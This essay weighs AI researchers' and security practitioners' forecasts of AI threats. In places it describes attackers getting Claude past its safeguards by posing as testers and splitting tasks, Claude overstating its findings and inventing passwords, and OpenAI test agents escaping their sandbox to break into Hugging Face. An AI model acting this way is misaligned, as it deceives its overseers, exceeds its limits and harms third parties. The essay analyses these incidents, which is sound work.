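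Operational knowledge sometimes exposes a plain mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes a report from MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, which estimated that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. The estimate apparently relied on the assumption that any gang known to have used AI for anything also used it to write malware. The leading gangs employ their own programmers and refine their code in real attacks, which a chatbot can't do. The publishers temporarily withdrew the report after several security researchers dismissed the figure.

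The forum study also leaves out closed groups, large criminal organisations and states, because it covers only forums that anyone can join. Even on those forums, people with a profitable trick have good reason to keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would by now have produced a trade in tools and guides. That is persuasive for cheap, high-volume crime but not for espionage, because spies don't sell their methods on forums.

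AI companies see a different group of offenders. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. This doesn't contradict the forum study, because Anthropic counted only people it had already caught misusing Claude for hacking. Hughes and colleagues ran into the same selection problem when they used an AI model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. Those threads were longer and more detailed than the rest, and reading only them would have made such coding seem far more common on the forums than it was.

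Academic research on attacks against AI systems has also misjudged what attackers can do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or feeding it misleading inputs, with a 2023 survey of 271 people who worked with AI models or their data in industry. Most of the papers on corrupted training data assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of it, but 71.6% of respondents gave outsiders no access to their training data. In most papers on one kind of attack with misleading inputs, the attacker needed 100 to 1,000 queries to the model, a range that only 4.8% of respondents allowed. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

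Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favor, but they also found that all six attacks were possible against some real systems. About 35% of respondents ran systems that outsiders with no access to the model could attack using misleading inputs, and an attacker can look for those systems and ignore the rest. The survey predates AI agents, and its respondents were closer to AI researchers than to investigators. It shows that people can gain operational knowledge by running a system as well as by defending one.

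### What practitioners cannot see

Practitioners' knowledge has gaps in the areas that worry researchers most. Incident responders usually learn of a model's abilities when someone uses it in an attack. AI companies test their models before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards, so their staff may know about an ability months before anyone else. Until OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, few responders had reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in a break-in.

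Case files leave out undetected attacks. Careful intruders are harder to notice than clumsy ones, so the files probably make attackers look less capable than they are.

The third gap is people who have not yet acted. Someone who wanted to shut down a hospital ten years ago but didn't know how probably left no trace in police records. The same is probably true of a state that has entered a network unnoticed and is waiting for a war. A detective who has never met anyone like the would-be hospital attacker can't tell from the files whether such people are rare or lacked the means. AI would make a large difference if they lacked the means and very little if they are rare.

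### When experience makes a judgment reliable

Practitioners often rely on intuition, built up over years, about whether a plan would work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

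Confidence is not one of the conditions. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained confident.

An incident responder meets both conditions for much of the job. Intruders reuse tools and ways of getting in, and a responder who suspects a stolen password can often check the logs the same day. The feedback fails when an intruder survives the clean-up unnoticed, because the responder wrongly concludes that the clean-up worked. Kahneman and Klein describe environments like this, where people draw the wrong lesson from experience, as "wicked". Their example is an early 20th-century doctor whose predictions of which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was infecting them by examining their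 tongues without washing his hands.

A counter-terrorism analyst is in a much worse position, because attacks are few and plotters change their methods when the police catch others. If a warning leads to arrests, nobody finds out whether the suspects would have gone through with the attack. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists intelligence analysis among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly. The analyst may still be very good at a narrower task with quick feedback, such as recognising whether a message came from a known group.

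AI researchers can run a test on a model hundreds of times and get the results within days, so it makes sense to trust an experienced one about whether the next model will pass a similar test. But a test result does not show whether anyone was harmed. Forecasts for the 2030s are harder still. Kahneman and Klein point to Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than people who just read the newspapers, and conclude that the task is impossible. A researcher's predicted date for a global botnet and a practitioner's assurance that there will never be one are both forecasts of this kind.

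Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Even a skilled firefighter can be unprepared for a burning skyscraper with unusual structural damage. They add that real expertise includes noticing when a situation is unfamiliar. So a responder who can point out what is new about an AI-run attack may judge it better than one who insists it is like any other attack.

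### The espionage campaign of 2025

Security practitioners were divided over a case that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work.

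The report also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools.

Several practitioners objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the hard evidence from an intrusion that other defenders can use to look for the same attack on their own systems (*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no usable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. He thought the effect on defenders "should likely be zero", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks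 met with doubt* (2025). Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said readers still couldn't tell which tasks AI had really speeded up. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

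Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He conceded that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, but estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude.

Beaumont and Klein were mostly talking about different parts of the threat. If defenders can already detect every technique, AI has not made any single attempt more likely to succeed. But if AI lets a few operators do the work of ten, they can make more attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's article adds that Anthropic could end the campaign by closing the accounts, although hackers can switch to an open-source model, usually a weaker one.

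Other people with practical experience accepted the report. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) called the incident consequential for American security when it asked Anthropic to testify. Rob T. Lee, who later criticised Amodei, treated the campaign as real in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* and argued that existing defences were not built for it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WDBO, reported that the company included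 samples of malicious code and prompts this time, which is some of what Easterly had asked for. It also quoted Anthropic's warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how many lone criminals now work at that level.

All of this evidence comes from one company, which can see only its own model. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that AI agents can break into a real company, because METR investigated it independently, but it doesn't answer Tentler because OpenAI had deliberately reduced those agents' safeguards. People who doubted in 2025 that agents could carry out a real intrusion turned out to be wrong, but it is still reasonable to doubt Anthropic's 80–90% figure because the company has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check it.

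### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has a version of the practitioners' argument. Many laboratory skills are tacit, meaning people learn them by practice and can't easily write them down. On this view, a novice couldn't produce a virus even with a chatbot that answered every question about viruses.

Computer-based tests seem to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the tasks involved no laboratory work.

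Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the physical test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the process of producing a virus. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without their usual safety filters. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

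The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. The specialists among them made a large error despite knowing the field. Their forecast of 27% was far above the actual figure, by more than chance could explain.

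The trial is weaker evidence on how much AI helps. With only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, a range that includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

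The participants' experience was closer to the practitioners' view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and heavier AI users did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to think AI had helped them less, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The organisers provided a working laboratory and its supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

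The results also raise a problem for the argument about tacit skill. Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, was managed by 55% of the novices without AI and 69% of those with it, though specialists had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher. Far fewer novices completed the other core tasks, and on one of those the models often gave wrong information. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The practitioners were right that most novices would fail, but better AI may remove some of the obstacles.

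## Testing whether expectations of AI progress explain the disagreement

Practitioners often say that AI researchers are technical optimists, who expect too much from AI because they work on it. That would be a third possible cause of the disagreement. But the accusation covers both forecasts of what AI will be able to do and forecasts of how those abilities will affect the world. A researcher can underestimate AI's future abilities and still overestimate their effects.

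### Forecasts of what AI can do

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another to change them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

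Participants had forecast AI's scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
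|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. A practitioner who had discounted the experts' forecasts as hype in 2022 would have been less accurate than the experts.

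Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there the experts' forecasts were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. So specialists may well lean towards expecting progress in their own field, but we can't tell from that whether they are wrong about any particular technology.

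Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Practitioners who start from "no change" are therefore using a good default, but that default would have been wrong on all four AI results.

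The institute also checked whether accuracy on the short-run questions correlated with views about long-run dangers, and all the correlations were close to zero. The experts' better forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore no evidence that their estimates of catastrophe are better too.

### From a virology test to an epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

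Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The biologists had underestimated AI's abilities, much as the tournament's participants had.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now about 1.5%, but later forecasts were much lower. After o3 had matched the virologists, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 as 0.3%. They used a slightly wider definition, counting any outbreak that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a result can seem more alarming as a hypothetical than it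 does once a model has achieved it and no epidemic has followed.

The same forecasters then learned that AI had given novices no significant advantage in the laboratory trial described in the previous section. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, but it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

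The three groups made different mistakes about the trial. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it. The median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%, and the actual rates were about 7% and 5%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while superforecasters expected it to double. Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well novices would do in a laboratory with only the internet to help them. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy.

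The forecasters' predictions for later trials may turn out too low. The median forecaster now expects 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest case of experts expecting too much of AI in practice comes from METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools on each one. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

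Before the results came in, 54 machine learning experts from AI companies and universities forecast that AI would cut the programmers' time per task by 38%, and 34 economists forecast 39%. The programmers expected a cut of 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

AI researchers were too optimistic, but no more so than economists. The programmers, who had the most operational knowledge, made the closest predictions but still got the direction wrong.

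METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

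METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard matters little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects their answers are closer to the truth.

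By November METR was studying the AI companies themselves. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. So the machine learning experts who expected a large speed-up in early 2025 were wrong about those tools and those programmers, but one of the companies that build the models did later speed up a lot.

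### How experts can make both mistakes

Benchmarks measure performance on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, which can leave out work a programmer must do before other people will accept the result. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from their trial, but left out documentation, skipped important tests or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checked only the core would have counted many of these attempts as successes.

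Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and much of the knowledge that mattered was unwritten. The AI was unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also too optimistic about the AI, which led them to use it where it didn't help. Benchmark scores are of little use in judging most of these causes, so a forecaster could have predicted Claude's scores perfectly and still been wrong about the trial's result.

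The two errors can also cancel out, so that neither is noticed. Suppose a researcher gives a dangerous capability a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date and a 30% chance of causing serious harm if it does, for a total risk of 6%. If the capability was in fact certain to arrive and its true chance of causing serious harm is 6%, her total is right but both of her estimates are wrong. When the capability arrives, she replaces the 20% with 100% and keeps the 30%, so her total becomes 30%, five times too high. A practitioner who sees this jump may conclude that she is exaggerating, although she was right to change the first estimate and had never had reason to check the second.

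Forecasters don't always err in these directions. A survey at the end of 2024 asked people to forecast AI in 2025. About half the questions concerned benchmarks and half real-world effects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how prominent AI would become in public opinion. An AI researcher who graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence had guessed somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

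However, customers may pay for a tool that doesn't help them if they believe it does. Becker's programmers, for example, believed in a tool that was slowing them down. Harm from a cyberattack depends on whether the attack works, so higher-than-forecast revenue is poor evidence that forecasts of harm are also too low.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Some forecasters now expect much greater progress, much sooner. The AI Futures Project is the easiest of these groups to follow because it regularly updates its predictions. It wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

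The project uses two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that a company would choose to have it and no human researchers rather than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| 2026 | What the forecasters concluded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
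| February | AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* | They graded the scenario's predictions |
| April | Automated Coder: Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | The length of coding task that AI can complete was doubling about every 4 months, not every 5.5 |
| August | Slightly earlier dates again | Three methods gave similar answers |
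| November | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August update and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland and colleagues. The November change was the largest. In August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. Lifland and colleagues read METR's estimate as meaning that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the project's statistical model had given that less than a 4% chance.

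Others read the same report differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, worries that some people are overreacting, and says many of them are only now making changes they should have made months earlier.

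### Why past underestimates don't settle the matter

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, but they haven't all erred in the same direction, so their record doesn't show that today's forecasts are too low. The *AI 2027* team expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, then in August 2026 gave too little weight to the acceleration that METR reported in November. Predicting faster progress would have improved the tournament's 2022 forecasts but made this team's 2025 forecasts worse.

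The tournament's four AI results are also weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they seem. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, but all four depended on the same advances in language models. At the other extreme, if the Olympiad gold could happen only if the other three results did too, the chance of all four would be the experts' 8.6% for the gold. A result with an 8.6% chance is surprising, but it doesn't prove a bias that will continue.

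Forecasters also learn from past errors. Someone who is 40% sure today, and who expects new evidence to move her up to 60% or down to 20%, must think the two equally likely. If she thought a rise was more likely, she should already be above 40%. Past underestimates are a good reason to ask forecasters whether they have adjusted for them. Adding a correction without asking may correct for the same error twice.

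Small changes in the assumptions can move the dates by more than a year. In August the AI Futures Project published a simple formula for when an Automated Coder will arrive. If AI makes programmers *s* times as fast today, and the extra speed (*s* − 1) doubles every *d* months, the wait until AI makes them 20 times as fast is:

months = *d* × log₂(19 / (*s* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were *s* = 2 and *d* = 5, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. If *d* is 3.6 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date becomes November 2027. If *s* is only 1.2, the top of the range he took from METR's second trial, it becomes about May 2029. METR thinks its trial understates the effect, which supports his higher *s*. But the November 2027 date depends on employees' reports of their own speed, and Becker's programmers misjudged theirs by about 40 percentage points.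 Kokotajlo replies that a constant exaggeration would not create a rising trend.

The evidence from Anthropic is also hard to check. The company redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Better tests may not resolve the uncertainty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

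Different expectations of AI progress probably explained little of the disagreement in the first half of 2026, when the national security professionals in the IST survey expected AGI at about the same time as professional forecasters did. The two groups' expectations may differ more now, because the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates after METR's report in November, and nobody has published a new survey of practitioners since then.

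## Checking past assessments against events

Base rates, operational knowledge and expectations of AI progress help explain why the two groups disagree, but we need forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose have been better. Most large collections of scored forecasts come from intelligence analysts and officials judging international affairs, and have little to do with AI. Forecasts about AI threats are fewer, and many are worded too loosely to score.

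### How accurate analysts and officials have been

During the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters, US intelligence agencies also ran an internal prediction market. Staff with access to secret information traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a contract's price served as a probability. Goldstein and colleagues (2015) compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions about world affairs. The project's best method had an average daily Brier score of 0.15, about 35% better than the market's 0.23.

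*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of studies that compare the two, gives several reasons to doubt the common claim that this proves superforecasters beat analysts with secret information by 30%. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1. Goldstein and colleagues also picked it as the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the agencies' market, and a simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Much of the 35% therefore probably came from the way the project combined its forecasts.

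The study also can't show how much expertise helps, because the analysts chose which questions to answer and may have answered some outside their fields. One reader of the review pointed out that a specialist in Horn of Africa politics may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

A Canadian study provides better evidence on forecasts that analysts make as part of their job. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) collected 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from reports that one intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Subject specialists determined the outcomes. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Giving the overall rate at which the forecast events happened as the probability every time would have scored 0.240.

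The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The forecasts matched events much more closely when Mandel and Barnes changed 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale. It is less clear how difficult the forecasts were. In one, analysts were almost certain that distrust between a country and a group would stop their relationship of convenience from becoming a stronger alliance, a forecast that would come true as long as nothing changed.

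American reports are harder to score because their writers usually express likelihood in words. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), analysts read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. On average, reading the reports did not make the analysts more accurate. Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that the same analysts' personal forecasts had been as accurate as the agencies' prediction market. According to technicalities and colleagues, these readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. The score of a forecast expressed in words therefore depends partly on who converts the words into numbers.

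The largest study of officials is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 answers. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and others were forecasts.

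Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence outweighed its benefit. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than 0.250.

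Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the chance that whatever a question proposes is true. For example, half of them estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to two opposite questions like these should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. An official asked for the chance that AI will shut down ten hospitals may therefore give too high an estimate because the question describes a shutdown.

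The officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts underconfident, so no single correction suits both. Friedman advises officials to treat a claim they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, but applying that advice to the Canadian reports would have made good forecasts much worse. The difference is probably that the Canadians were writing finished assessments on subjects they followed for a living, while Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects. Friedman presents the results as evidence about intuition only. An agency's written judgement deserves more trust than a figure one of its officials gives on the spot.

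None of these studies covers detectives, incident responders or AI researchers. The closest equivalent for AI researchers is the 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall.

### Nine forecasts about AI threats

Nobody has kept a comparable score for AI threats, but some forecasts are specific enough to check. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecasts how many software vulnerabilities the public catalogue will record each year. The World Economic Forum surveys experts to rank global risks. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters estimated the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure. State of AI, a yearly review of the AI industry, makes predictions for the following 12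 months and grades them. Salmon's *AI-fuelled cyber onslaught to hit critical systems by 2026* (2025) gathers security specialists' warnings about the coming year.

| Who | When | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | January 2024 | False information, including AI-generated content, is the top global risk for two years (no probability) | Few influential deepfakes in the 2024 elections | Too high on election deepfakes |
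| NCSC | January 2024 | More attacks, with greater impact, within two years: "almost certainly" (95% or more) | Nationally significant incidents in Britain rose from 89 to 204 in a year | Right on numbers; AI's share unknown |
| NCSC | January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI before 2025: "unlikely" (25–35%) | The first publicly reported AI-run espionage campaign came in 2025 | Right |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027: "unlikely" (25–35%) | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Happened, on a plain reading |
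| State of AI | October 2025 | An AI attack leads to an emergency NATO or UN debate within a year (no probability) | None by the site's last update before grading | Wrong so far |
| Specialists quoted by Salmon | December 2025 | A sharper escalation of attacks on infrastructure in 2026 | No agreed measure | Impossible to score |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 to July 2026 | State attack using AI disrupts G20 infrastructure before 1 July 2026: 4% | Did not happen | Right; Brier score 0.0016 |
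| FIRST | February 2026 | About 59,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 | More than 100,000 by mid-November | Far too low |
| Five Eyes agencies | June 2026 | AI transforms cyber operations in months, not years | Record numbers of patches, but no matching rise in exploitation by November | Too early and too vague |

Of the forecasts marked right, the NCSC's first has the weakest evidence behind it. The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled between the year to August 2024 and the year to August 2025, but the figure for the following year was 80. These counts depend on what victims report and how officials grade it, and nobody knows how many of the incidents involved AI.

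### The 4% forecast

The RAND question opened on 19 December 2025. To count, an attack had to involve substantial use of AI, according to credible reports. A government, security firm or similar body had to link it to a state, and it had to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 countries. Each requirement was fairly easy to meet. AI-written phishing messages counted as substantial use of AI, and a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss counted as disruption.

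No attack met all the requirements, so the Brier score for the crowd's final forecast of 4% is 0.04², or 0.0016. If one had, the score would have been 0.96², or 0.92. Some tournaments add the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes", which doubles every score, so scores from two sources may not be on the same scale.

The score overstates the forecasters' accuracy because it uses their last forecast before the question closed, 4%, made when almost no time remained for an attack. It would be fairer to average the error over every day since December, as in the comparison with the intelligence market.

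The question's background quotes a survey in which half the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations reported facing an AI-powered attack in the past year. Most of those attacks evidently didn't cause the kind of disruption the question required. Espionage didn't count, which excluded campaigns like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Nor did an attack count if investigators failed to detect the use of AI or identify a state behind it. So the forecasters were right about the question as written, but the outcome doesn't rule out that a state used AI in a disruptive attack.

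### Whether the Hugging Face break-in counts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when agents running on them escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

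Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had already suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hack a significant security incident during an evaluation.

Fourteen months earlier, the NCSC had judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely up to 2027, and that skilled people would need to stay involved. There are reasonable arguments that the July break-in doesn't contradict this. The assessment was about human attackers, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. And the assessment doesn't define "advanced", so the word could be reserved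 for long, stealthy operations like those spies run, whereas Hugging Face caught this break-in within days.

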